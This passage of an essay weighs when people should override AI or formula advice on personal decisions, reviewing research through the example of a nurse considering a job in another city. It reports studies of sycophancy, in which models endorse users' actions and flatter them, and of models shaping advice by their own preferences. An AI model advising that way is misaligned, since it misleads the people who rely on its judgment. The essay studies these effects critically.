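In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and the results were more favorable for creating things such as text or images. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI system, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI system was stronger.

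This matches the results of Goldberg and of Leli and Filskov, in a much larger collection of studies. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. If the pattern still holds, overriding the AI now does harm on more tasks than it did then, because AI systems outperform people on more tasks.

Newer studies complicate the average in both directions. In the Vinas experiments, doctors had better evidence than the AI system but failed to use it, although the older studies would lead one to expect a gain in that situation. Vinas and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zöller and others in which doctors and AI together made better diagnoses than either alone. But that study pooled diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately. No doctor had to decide whether to accept or reject a model's answer, so the result gives little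 support for overriding but considerable support for getting a second, independent answer. The bail study also shows that an average can hide a minority who gain from having the last word.

### Why people override too much or too little

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones, such as predictions of how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. Yet a rule that is right 75% of the time will be wrong in one case out of four, so seeing it fail once adds almost nothing to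 what people could learn from its accuracy figure.

People also like to have some control. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe studies in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to adjust an algorithm's answer. Being able to adjust the answer made them more willing to use the algorithm at all, so a little freedom to override may be worth the lost accuracy if people would otherwise ignore the advice.

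Feeling unique is another reason. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported in 2019 that people resisted medical AI because they expected it to overlook what was special about them. Those who felt most different from others resisted most. The reluctance disappeared when people were choosing care for somebody else, which is hard to explain by a general belief that the AI is inaccurate, since that belief would apply equally to other people's care.

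The opposite error is *automation bias*, in which a person follows a system despite having information that contradicts it. This can be an error of omission, as when a pilot misses a problem because no alarm sounded, or of commission, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary procedure because the software suggested it. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people rely on such systems more when they are short of time or the task is complicated. They add that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with an answer that someone could in principle check at the time, such as reading a scan or finding a fault in a machine. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do. If that division holds, someone asking about the future of her own career should worry more about overriding too readily. But the bail judges in Kentucky were also forecasting, and the recommendation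 strongly influenced their decisions.

Fear of blame probably accounts for some of this, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model and in Albright's explanation of the Kentucky judges' behavior. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that holding people accountable makes them less prone to automation bias. Both can be true if the effect depends on what people expect to have to explain. Having to show that they checked carefully gives people a reason to look for errors. If they only have to explain their decision when they override the advice, they have a reason to follow it.

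### What carries over to a person's own life

Most of the people in these studies were making judgments about others. Longoni and her colleagues did ask people about their own care, but they measured willingness to use medical AI, not whether people who rejected its advice were better off. Angelova and colleagues mention a more relevant study, in which Amy Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. This may be because they know more, but the finding doesn't show whether they were better off for departing from the guidelines.

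The nurse has far more private information than a bail judge with a short report. She is forty-one and has lived with her daughter for thirteen years. This is the best reason to think she could do better than the judges' record suggests. But the weaker judges had read the same reports as the better ones, and the extra facts made their decisions worse. Knowing more than the algorithm helped only if the judge could also tell which facts mattered. The better judges said they looked at practical matters such as money, health and addiction. For the nurse, these might include her savings and who would be at home with her daughter during night shifts.

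She also has more at stake emotionally. Suppose a friend tells her on Monday about a move that ended in debt and divorce, and by Tuesday the assistant's advice to accept looks reckless. The judges' reaction to a frightening case was gone by the fourth shift. She can wait for part of the ten days she has to reply and see whether she still objects. Her own fears may last longer than a judge's alarm about a stranger, so waiting is a reasonable but untested precaution.

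A person deciding about her own life can't find out whether she is one of the few whose overrides help. Researchers needed thousands of cases to establish that such judges exist, and experience didn't distinguish them from the rest. Someone who has changed cities twice has no comparable record. It is safer for her to assume that her forecasts resemble the majority's, at least when the advice comes from a source whose accuracy someone has measured, which may or may not be true of a chatbot.

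The 90% figure also covers only forecasts. Angelova and colleagues could call an override a mistake because the law gave the judges a single aim, and Hoffman and colleagues could do so because the companies wanted workers who stayed. If the nurse accepts a riskier job because she cares more about her work than the assistant assumed, a researcher who counted only regrets might wrongly count her choice as a mistake.

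The hotline workers' success is probably the easiest to repeat. They had the original records, so they could notice what a score had missed without being better forecasters than the tool. The nurse can likewise ask the assistant what its prediction is based on and compare that with what she knows. If its figure of $150 a month leaves out the city hospital's extra pay for weekend shifts, she can correct it.

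## Whether AI life advice deserves the trust that formulas earned

The nurse can correct the assistant's sum about rent and shift pay, but she can't check its 35% chance of regret in the same way. Someone who knows the research on formulas might tell her to trust the number anyway, on this argument:

1. Tested formulas predict what will happen to people at least as well as human judgment does.
2. An AI system's advice is like a tested formula's prediction.
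3. People should act on the more accurate prediction.
4. The nurse should therefore follow the AI system's advice.

The evidence supports the first premise, at least for questions with a short list of outcomes and good records of past cases. The argument also needs the second premise, which researchers have tested much less. The third leaves out how the person ranks the outcomes, which no forecast can determine.

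Comparing AI advice to formulas is partly justified. An AI system doesn't get tired or bored, and it has processed more accounts of moves, marriages and illnesses than any adviser could read. It can also look up an existing formula and apply it. If doctors have a tested risk score for a patient's condition and the system enters the right facts, the result is as good as the score. The doubt is about questions that have no formula, where the system has to make its own forecast.

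### What a chatbot lacks

Goldberg's rule answered one fixed question, always gave the same answer for the same profile, and was right about 70% of the time on new cases. A chatbot asked "Should I leave my husband?" has no fixed outcome to predict, because the user hasn't said whether she means her own happiness, her income or her children's welfare. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different replies. There is no public record of how earlier users' marriages went after they took its advice. It also has only the user's account to go on, whereas the files Burgess used contained many questionable impressions but weren't written by the parolees.

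*Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* (2024), by André Cruz, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, tested whether language models can give sensible probabilities about individuals. It gave models descriptions of people from US census surveys and asked, for example, how likely each person was to have a high income. The models' probabilities were informative, but models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, tended to be overconfident. Those models are now old, and the questions were about people's present circumstances rather than the results of a decision.

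*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and compared two highly rated human comments on each with replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, judged the replies without knowing where each came from. They ranked both models above the top human comment, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o, the older model, did better than GPT-5 on everything except eagerness to please, so a model with better scores on standard tests doesn't necessarily give better advice. But nobody in the study followed the advice, so high ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how often it works. Experienced people can find a judgment convincing and still be wrong, as Goldberg's psychologists often were.

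### Answers that change with the question

Part of a formula's advantage is its consistency, and chatbots are less consistent. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study, led by Andrew Bean, of people using chatbots for medical decisions. Slight changes in a question produced very different answers. Models that had done well on standard tests did much worse with real users, who often didn't know which facts to provide and had trouble telling good information from bad.

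In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected questions that ordinary adults would ask an AI system about saving and investing, and put them to GPT-5.2. The model advised men to hold a larger share of their savings in stocks than women. About two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different questions. The rest arose because the model gave different advice on identical questions when the writer was labeled as a man or a woman. Gender could be relevant, since women live longer on average, but few users would expect the label to change their advice.

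A model can also give one answer in a test and another in conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked ChatGPT-5.5 how to divide £97 between a person and a malaria charity. In all 20 trials it gave the full £97 to the charity. When it discussed the same choice with participants and suggested an amount, the average was about £37, close to the human advisers' £36. The researchers think the model accommodated the views of the person it was talking to. But Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that five models gave simulated users donation advice that matched the models' own preferences, which raises the question of whose goals such advice serves.

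Different models can also give different advice based on the same facts. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave two OpenAI models the same table of 11 pension products. One recommended an aggressive portfolio with a few risky products, and the other a more cautious and varied one. In *AI for life strategy advice*, a writer with a doctorate in philosophy asked eight tools to improve the same set of life goals and rated their answers on a scale from −5 to 5. The scores ranged from −2 to 4. One version of Claude got the lowest score and another got the highest, though both had received the same long set of instructions. These scores are one person's impressions, but they show why a good experience with one version is weak evidence about the next.

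The nurse can test her assistant's consistency by asking her question in five new conversations, changing the order of the facts each time and giving no hint of what she would prefer. If she minds a failed move and a missed one equally, her threshold is 50%. Estimates ranging from 20% to 60% would fall on both sides of that threshold, so the original 35% would be little help. If all five were close to 35%, she would know that the assistant is consistent, but it could still be wrong. The Illinois parole tables were perfectly consistent in the years when they predicted too many violations.

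### How predictable lives are

Even a consistent system can't predict outcomes that the available facts don't determine. The best-known test of how well data predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed several thousand US families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organizers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected up to the child's ninth year. The teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. These included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

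The organizers scored the predictions with a measure called *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everybody)

An *R*² of 1 is perfect, and an *R*² of 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, such as trouble paying for food or rent, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because *R*² uses squared errors, the typical error was only about 11% (1 − √0.8) smaller than from guessing the average for grades and hardship, and about 2.5% (1 − √0.95) smaller for the rest. A simple formula using four facts did almost as well as the best entries.

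If regret after a move is about as hard to predict as eviction or job loss, a well-calibrated forecast will usually be close to the average. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the nurses given a 40% forecast regret moving. Suppose that 30% of nurses who move regret it, and that the best available forecasts are well calibrated and have an *R*² of 0.05. The variance of such forecasts is *R*² × *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the overall rate of regret. Here that is 0.05 × 0.21, or 0.0105, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.10, so most nurses would get a forecast between 20% and 40%. A 35% forecast would be reasonable but would add little information beyond the average, and an assistant that often gave forecasts of 5% or 85% would be overconfident.

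Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to learn why their lives had been hard to predict, and published the results in 2024. Some outcomes depended on events after the last survey, and others on circumstances that the surveys had never covered. A model may also be trained on too few families to learn an unusual pattern, a problem that more data can help with. Also in 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues reported that a model trained on Danish government records of health, work and income predicted early death better than life tables and other standard methods, but a chatbot usually has only the information its user has given it.

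The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge used methods from 2017, and AI has improved enormously since. But the four-fact formula's success suggests that the teams were limited more by a lack of useful facts than by their methods. A newer AI system might still do better by asking good questions about what the surveys missed.

The nurse can't foresee later events either, so neither her forecast nor the AI's deserves much weight. If neither can estimate the odds reliably, the decision depends more on how bad a failed move would be and whether she could reverse it.

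### Advice that agrees with the user

A formula gives the same answer whatever the person hopes to hear, but an AI system may agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This tendency, called *sycophancy*, comes partly from training, because companies adjust models using people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

The best-known study of sycophancy in personal advice is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026). In it, 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants then considered conflicts with other people, using either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got sycophantic advice were less willing to try to repair the conflict, but they trusted the model more, rated its answers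 more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may be one reason for the effect.

Maier and colleagues object that most of the human replies in the 11-model comparison came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. Their donation study offers a fairer comparison, because human advisers and ChatGPT-5.5 held live conversations about the same choice under similar instructions. The model affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never openly challenged anyone, and human advisers did so only 3% of the time. The newer model was therefore still more affirming than humans in a fairer comparison, although agreeing with someone about a donation isn't necessarily a mistake, since there is no correct amount to give.

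Participants noticed that the model agreed with them more, but they thought an adviser was less manipulative when it seemed more sycophantic, whether it was a person or a model. The nurse therefore can't count on feeling manipulated if an assistant is telling her what she wants to hear.

Sycophancy also makes agreement weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose an assistant endorses 90% of users' good plans and 80% of their bad ones. If a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, the assistant's approval raises the chance that the plan is good from 50% to only 53%. Its disapproval lowers the chance to 33%, because it disapproves of bad plans twice as often as good ones. The same pattern holds for any assistant that approves of nearly everything. If the nurse has made clear that she wants the job and the assistant still advises against it, she should take the advice more seriously than if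 it had agreed.

### Asking again with the missing fact

Unlike someone using a fixed formula, a chatbot user can type in a broken-leg fact and ask again. This should remove many of the cases where people once had good reason to override. It may also work better than overriding, because people are often poor at combining a new fact with what they already know.

Once the assistant's answer properly accounts for her mother's illness, the nurse can't reject it as uninformed on that point. To reject it, she would need another fact that it leaves out, a reason to think the assistant misjudged this one, or a different view of what matters.

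Some private information is hard to share with an AI. The nurses who cared for newborns could sense an infection before they could explain how they knew. A person may also prefer not to tell a company about a partner's drinking. Others don't realize that a fact matters, as the Oxford study found. Before arguing with the assistant, the nurse could ask which facts would change its recommendation and say whether they apply to her.

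The second answer may also change for a bad reason. A user who adds a fact after the first answer often reveals that she didn't like it. Suppose 100 users each add a fact, and 20 of these facts should reverse the advice. A sycophantic system reverses its advice for 16 of the 20, but also for 32 of the other 80, so only a third of its reversals are justified. A steadier system reverses its advice for the same 16 and only four of the others, so 80% of its reversals are justified. With either system, the user may see only a new answer with plausible reasons.

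The nurse can guard against this by starting a new conversation with all the facts, including the new one, and leaving out the first answer. She can also ask the question twice, once saying she hopes to move and once saying she hopes to stay. If the recommendation changes with the hope she states, she can learn little from it about the job. These precautions are based on reasoning about sycophancy, not on trials of whether they improve decisions.

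### The UK trial of personal advice

The largest trial of everyday personal advice from AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and Limbic, a company that develops AI for mental health care. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for GPT-4o. An August 2026 version has nearly three times as many participants and adds models from Meta and Google. Its results appear in two Japanese summaries, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026) and *AIに人生相談した結果？* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026).

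Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being, then talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships. The rest discussed their hobbies or interests as a comparison group. For the people discussing problems, the researchers also varied whether they told the chatbot to emphasize safety, whether they told it to give practical steps, and whether it received the person's details and questionnaire answers. This produced eight versions of the advice. Participants answered the mood and well-being questions again right after the conversation and two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed the advice.

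| | First version, 2025 | Version of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3% |
| Followed advice in the hobby group | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Replies a safety filter judged possibly harmful | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| People who would have seen such a reply without the filter | 0.96% | 1.13% |

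Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference was gone and both groups had returned to their starting levels. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, this was true of all three models. People who said they had followed the advice reported a rise in well-being, but so did people in the hobby group who had followed theirs.

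In the August version, people followed health advice most often and career advice least, a gap of nearly ten percentage points. According to 山下, more than 65% followed advice even when the potential consequences were serious. In the first version, giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that many weren't just looking for approval. The model's overall sycophancy had no clear relation to whether people followed its advice, but when Luettgau and colleagues looked at the parts of sycophancy separately, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them.

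Participants reported all of this themselves. Some may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers, and others may have planned to do what the chatbot suggested anyway. Three-quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did more than half of the hobby group, whose conversations weren't meant to provide any. Discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby therefore raised the share by about 20 percentage points. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how many people would have done the same things without one.

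The well-being result is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. On average, a single conversation about a problem did no more for well-being than one about hobbies. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because twenty minutes of advice on an ordinary problem may be too little to affect a general measure of well-being, and a career change that proves worthwhile after two years could easily feel worse after three weeks.

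The trial also doesn't show what would have happened if more people had overridden the advice. The researchers didn't decide who would follow it, and people who were already ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better. People were hardly more selective when the stakes were high, which is the most important result for deciding when to override advice. Some may have checked the advice first, but anyone who didn't gave an untested source the kind of trust that formulas have to earn through testing.

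### Repeated conversations

Longer use might have different effects. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no personal information, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and the third's had each person's answers to a detailed survey. Over the five days, people in all three groups became more willing to act on the advice, came to see the model as more competent, and felt closer to it.

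By the end, people in the first two groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than at the start. The survey group showed no such drop with friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a model with a large file of personal data seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation. Every group used AI, so the trial also can't show that the conversations caused the drop. If they did, that would be a drawback, since other people are an obvious source of a second opinion on AI advice.

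Specialized programs have had mixed results. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested an AI-powered mental health app with 1,964 Mexican women in psychological distress. Over six months, it improved their mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations. This is good evidence for a program of care but little evidence about one-off advice on a decision. Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* describes a trial of a fitness app in which the AI coach changed how people thought about exercise, but people became more active by about the same amount with or without it.

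### How far advice moves a choice

In the pension experiment, Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among the 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either the aggressive or the cautious AI recommendation, chosen at random, and could revise their first choice. This let the researchers measure how much people changed their minds.

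About 81% of people changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation, going about halfway on average. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk in the hope of higher returns, but Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in expected return relative to risk. How much risk people took with their retirement money thus depended partly on which recommendation they happened to receive.

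Half the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation, which had no detectable effect on how closely they followed it. This could be a sign of deference, since people who follow advice because of its reasons should care what those reasons are. But participants could also find their own reasons by comparing the recommended portfolio with the table of products.

AI advice had no such effect in the donation study. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking with another person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This was so even though they considered the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The amount they had planned to give beforehand strongly predicted what they gave. Perhaps people are easier to influence when they face an unfamiliar table of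 investments than when they already know what they want, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

People may not notice how much they have deferred. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 experienced data analysts work with an AI agent on questions that had two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favor, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. More than half then said that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts were making professional judgments rather than decisions about their own lives, but the nurse might still benefit from writing down her own view before she reads the assistant's, so she can tell later which reasons were hers.

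AI advice can also correct common mistakes. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US four scenarios, each designed to provoke a known error. One was the sunk cost error, in which people stick with something because of what they have already put into it, such as a career they spent years training for. AI advice could reduce these errors, but its effect depended on the type of error and on how people received the advice. Some saw it automatically, some had to click for it, and others got advice that encouraged them to reflect.

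### Savings advice

Saving for retirement comes closer than most personal decisions to the conditions in which formulas do well. Economists have long records of investment returns and widely accepted advice based on them, such as keeping an emergency reserve, spreading money across many companies and holding fewer stocks with age. An AI that repeats this advice is relying on something others have tested.

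*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes how Choukhmane and colleagues tested AI financial advice. They asked 1,000 people to write questions about their finances, then used the answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to guide simulated people through entire working lives that included job losses and stock market crashes. The simulated people saved much more than real people usually do. Most of those over 30 had meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million, while about 40% of the people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000.

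The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. The models were slow to adjust spending after a job loss, and they told retired people to draw on their savings too slowly. The results also depended on who wrote the question. People who knew little about finance gave less information, and the advice they received left their simulated counterparts nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. For people who had never asked AI about money, the shortfall was nearly $100,000. A formula would have required the same facts from everyone.

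The simulated people did exactly what the models recommended, but real people probably wouldn't. Participants in the pension experiment moved only about a third of the way toward the recommendation. Someone who follows savings advice in good years but abandons it in a crash could do much worse than the simulation suggests. The researchers compared the results with economic theory and with people's actual savings, but they haven't tracked real users over decades.

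General advice can be sound even when the details are wrong. The UK consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on subjects such as personal finance, law and health. Some of the answers were inaccurate, unclear or risky enough to cost people money, according to its *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. Someone whose assistant recommends a cheap, diversified fund should still have a very good reason before choosing a stock that feels promising instead. But if the assistant also states a tax limit or a penalty for early withdrawal, it makes sense to look up the official figure before moving any money.

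## Goals, values and the right to decide for oneself

Savings advice can be right about returns, taxes and penalties and still not suit the person who asked for it. Someone who would rather work four days a week now than retire with $1 million can accept every figure in a plan and still turn it down. That person agrees with the prediction but ranks the results differently, so research comparing the predictions of formulas and experts is irrelevant to this kind of override.

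### Same forecast, different choices

Suppose a colleague on the nurse's ward gets the same job offer and the same 35% forecast of regret. The nurse thinks a failed move and missing a good one would be equally bad. Her colleague has just finished paying off a large debt and thinks a failed move would be three times as bad as missing a good one. The threshold for declining is a 50% chance of regret for the nurse and 25% for her colleague, so at 35% the nurse should accept and her colleague should decline.

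If an assistant gave both women the same advice, the advice would be wrong for one of them, and she could override it without doubting the 35% figure. If the nurse accepts and later regrets the move, her regret won't show that she chose badly, because she knew that about one in three such moves fails.

A person can also use a ranking as an excuse to dismiss a forecast she dislikes. She can always say that she cares more about something else, and nobody can prove her wrong. The nurse can guard against this by writing down, before she sees the forecast, how bad a failed move would be compared with a missed one. If she wants to change that ratio after reading an unwelcome number, it is probably because she dislikes the number.

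In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making in Health Care*, Bundorf and Polyakova (2024) make the same distinction between prediction and preferences. They expect AI to help a great deal with estimating the odds of each treatment outcome, but see no easy way for it to supply the patient's preferences. One common method finds people with similar characteristics and recommends what satisfied them. Bundorf and Polyakova object that this assumes those people chose well, and people who choose well wouldn't need advice. Another method builds in experts' judgment, which replaces the patient's preferences with the experts' own.

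Their chapter came out of a conference in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. A chatbot can ask a patient what she most wants to avoid. The objection to learning from similar people also seems too strong, because people who chose badly can still report how their choices turned out.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate how happy they will be after winning a prize or starting a relationship, and how unhappy they will be after a bad test result or a disability. These findings cast doubt on the common claim that people know best what will make them happy. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* summarizes this research and describes two experiments that Daniel Gilbert of Harvard and his colleagues published in 2009.

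In the first experiment, about 30 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some based the prediction on the man's photo and a profile he had written, and others only on another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, each woman saw the information she had not yet been given, so all of them began their dates with the same information. The predictions based on the other woman's report were off by about half as much as those based on the profile and photo.

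In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal their personality type. Half read descriptions of the three possible types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The others learned only how one student had felt when assigned the least flattering type. The researchers then assigned that type to everybody. Students who knew only the other student's reaction made prediction errors 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions.

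Three-quarters of the women thought that the profile and photo would have given the better prediction, and 84% would have preferred that information for a future date. Someone who is sure she can imagine life in a new city better than a stranger can describe it may be making the same mistake.

These were small studies of events that lasted a few minutes, and most students probably react to an unflattering label in much the same way. People's reactions to moving house vary more. Suppose 30% of nurses who move regret it, and the nurse asks a random nurse who has moved. That person's experience will match hers only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while predicting that she won't regret it would be right 70% of the time. A single stranger would be a poor guide, but ten or twenty reports would give her a rough rate of regret, and reports from nurses with teenage children would be more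 useful still.

Friends may help too. Helzer's *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* reports that people's forecasts of their own behavior and achievements correlate with what happens about as well as their peers' forecasts do, but that peers are less overoptimistic. If the nurse thinks she will settle in within three months and two old friends say a year, she should probably move her estimate toward theirs.

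### Levitt's coin tosses

Studies of short events can't show whether people choose well when they leave a job or a partner. To test this, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website in January 2013 where people struggling with a decision could let a virtual coin toss settle it (Levitt 2020, *Heads or Tails*). Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. Of the 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 were about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up and 762 about moving. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later, and about 30% of them also named a friend or relative he could ask.

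A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. On questions that independent raters considered important, those who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to report a change than those who got tails. On less important questions, such as whether to start a diet, the difference at two months was 36 points.

People who made an important change were happier six months later than people who didn't, but this could be because different kinds of people make changes. The coin gets around the problem, since chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt divided the difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in how many of them made a change:

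effect of a change = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share changing after heads − share changing after tails)

For important decisions at six months, this came to about 2.15 points. Levitt says the happiness scale has seven points in some places and ten in another, but some groups averaged above seven, which rules out a seven-point scale. At two months, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

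If undecided people judged their options correctly, those who made a change because of the coin toss should have ended up about as happy as those who didn't make one because of it. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. That counts against the claim that people know best, at least in close decisions. His participants were also poor at predicting what they would do. Of those who were certain they would make the change and then got tails, fewer than half had made it two months later.

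The 2.15-point estimate is much less solid than it looks. It implies that the heads group was only about 0.24 points happier than the tails group, because the formula divides that difference by 0.112, making it about nine times as large. This is valid only if the coin affected happiness solely by changing what people did. If getting heads also cheered some people up in another way, the formula would magnify that effect too. Allowing for chance alone, the range is roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points. For quitting a job, the estimate was 5.2 points, with a range from less than 1 to almost 10. The estimate for moving was too imprecise to show any effect.

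The participants were also unusual. Many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were undecided enough to consider tossing a coin. Many never answered the six-month survey, and those who had followed the coin toss were somewhat more likely to answer. Levitt found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply after heads, which would have been the most damaging bias. Friends' reports of the participants' happiness broadly matched what the participants reported.

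The study gives the nurse a modest reason to question advice that favors staying put. Her assistant treated a failed move as much worse than a missed opportunity to move, which encourages the same caution Levitt found. But the study provides little evidence about a 41-year-old with a daughter at school, and it gives someone who is clearly happy where she is no reason to leave.

### Knowing one's values

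Gilbert and Levitt tested predictions and choices against how people felt afterward, so neither study shows that people are wrong about what matters to them. A man who gives up a pleasant job to care for his dying father may expect to be less happy for a year and think it worth it. If he is as unhappy as he expected, a happiness survey would not reveal a mistake.

People don't always have a settled ranking, however. Bundorf and Polyakova point out that patients may not have well-formed preferences about the results of treatment, and that doctors often help to form them. An AI system could do some of this by asking questions. For example, it could ask the nurse whether she would accept the job if the chance of a failed move were 10%, then 20%, and so on until she hesitated. If she hesitates at 40%, the threshold formula implies that she considers a failed move 1.5 times as bad as a missed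 one (0.6/0.4). She would then narrowly accept at 35%.

Her answer still depends on how bad she imagines a failed move would feel. If she overestimates this, as people tend to do with misfortunes, she will set her threshold too low and turn down a move she should have made. She can correct for this by asking people whose moves went wrong how bad it was and how long it lasted. Other people can therefore improve the predictions her ranking relies on, but she still decides how much a bad year matters compared with work she is proud of.

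### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices even this is impossible. Her main example, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, is having a first child. The usual way to choose rationally is to estimate how good each outcome would be for oneself and how likely it is. But according to Paul, nobody can know what having a child of her own will be like until she has one, and that experience is a large part of what makes the outcome good or bad. A childless person therefore can't put a value on it.

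Becoming a parent can also change what a person cares about. Someone who now values travel and quiet may miss neither after having a child. If she decides by her present preferences, she ignores the ones she will have as a parent, but if she decides by those future preferences, she overrides what she cares about now. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become.

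Elizabeth Harman and other philosophers have replied that testimony can fill much of the gap. Someone who has never had a kidney stone doesn't know what one feels like, but she has excellent reason to avoid it because people who have had one say it was terrible. Parents can likewise report how good or bad parenthood has been without conveying what it is like. Gilbert's experiments partly support this reply, since one stranger's rating was more useful than a description of the event.

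Paul answers that people differ too much for averages to settle the matter, and that someone who decides based on other people's reports sets aside her own point of view on one of the most personal choices of her life. Testimony is also less reliable here than it was for Gilbert's speed daters, because parents who say they are glad they had children may be expressing preferences that parenthood gave them. People who stayed childless may be just as glad. If nearly everyone endorses the life they ended up with, their gladness is a weak guide to which life to choose. Reports of specific effects, such as lost sleep, money worries or strain between partners, are more useful because they depend less on how the person has changed.

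Levitt's study is almost no help in deciding whether to have a child. It included 415 coin tosses on that question, but the effect on happiness after six months could plausibly be anything from a loss of three points to a gain of two. Also, a baby conceived after the toss would not have been born by then.

An AI system could collect more accounts of parenthood than anyone could gather by asking around, and select those from people in a similar position. It could also look for accounts from people who regret having children, who may be reluctant to tell a friend. But it can't tell how typical these accounts are, since people who write about their lives online are not a random sample, and it can't give the user the experience of having a child. If Paul is right, a single score for "having a child" would be a mistake, however much data went into it.

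Most personal decisions fall well short of this. The nurse has lived in the city before and knows how to do the job. She can imagine much of the new life, though she may not be able to judge in advance what living far from her aging mother would be like.

### Raz on accepting authority

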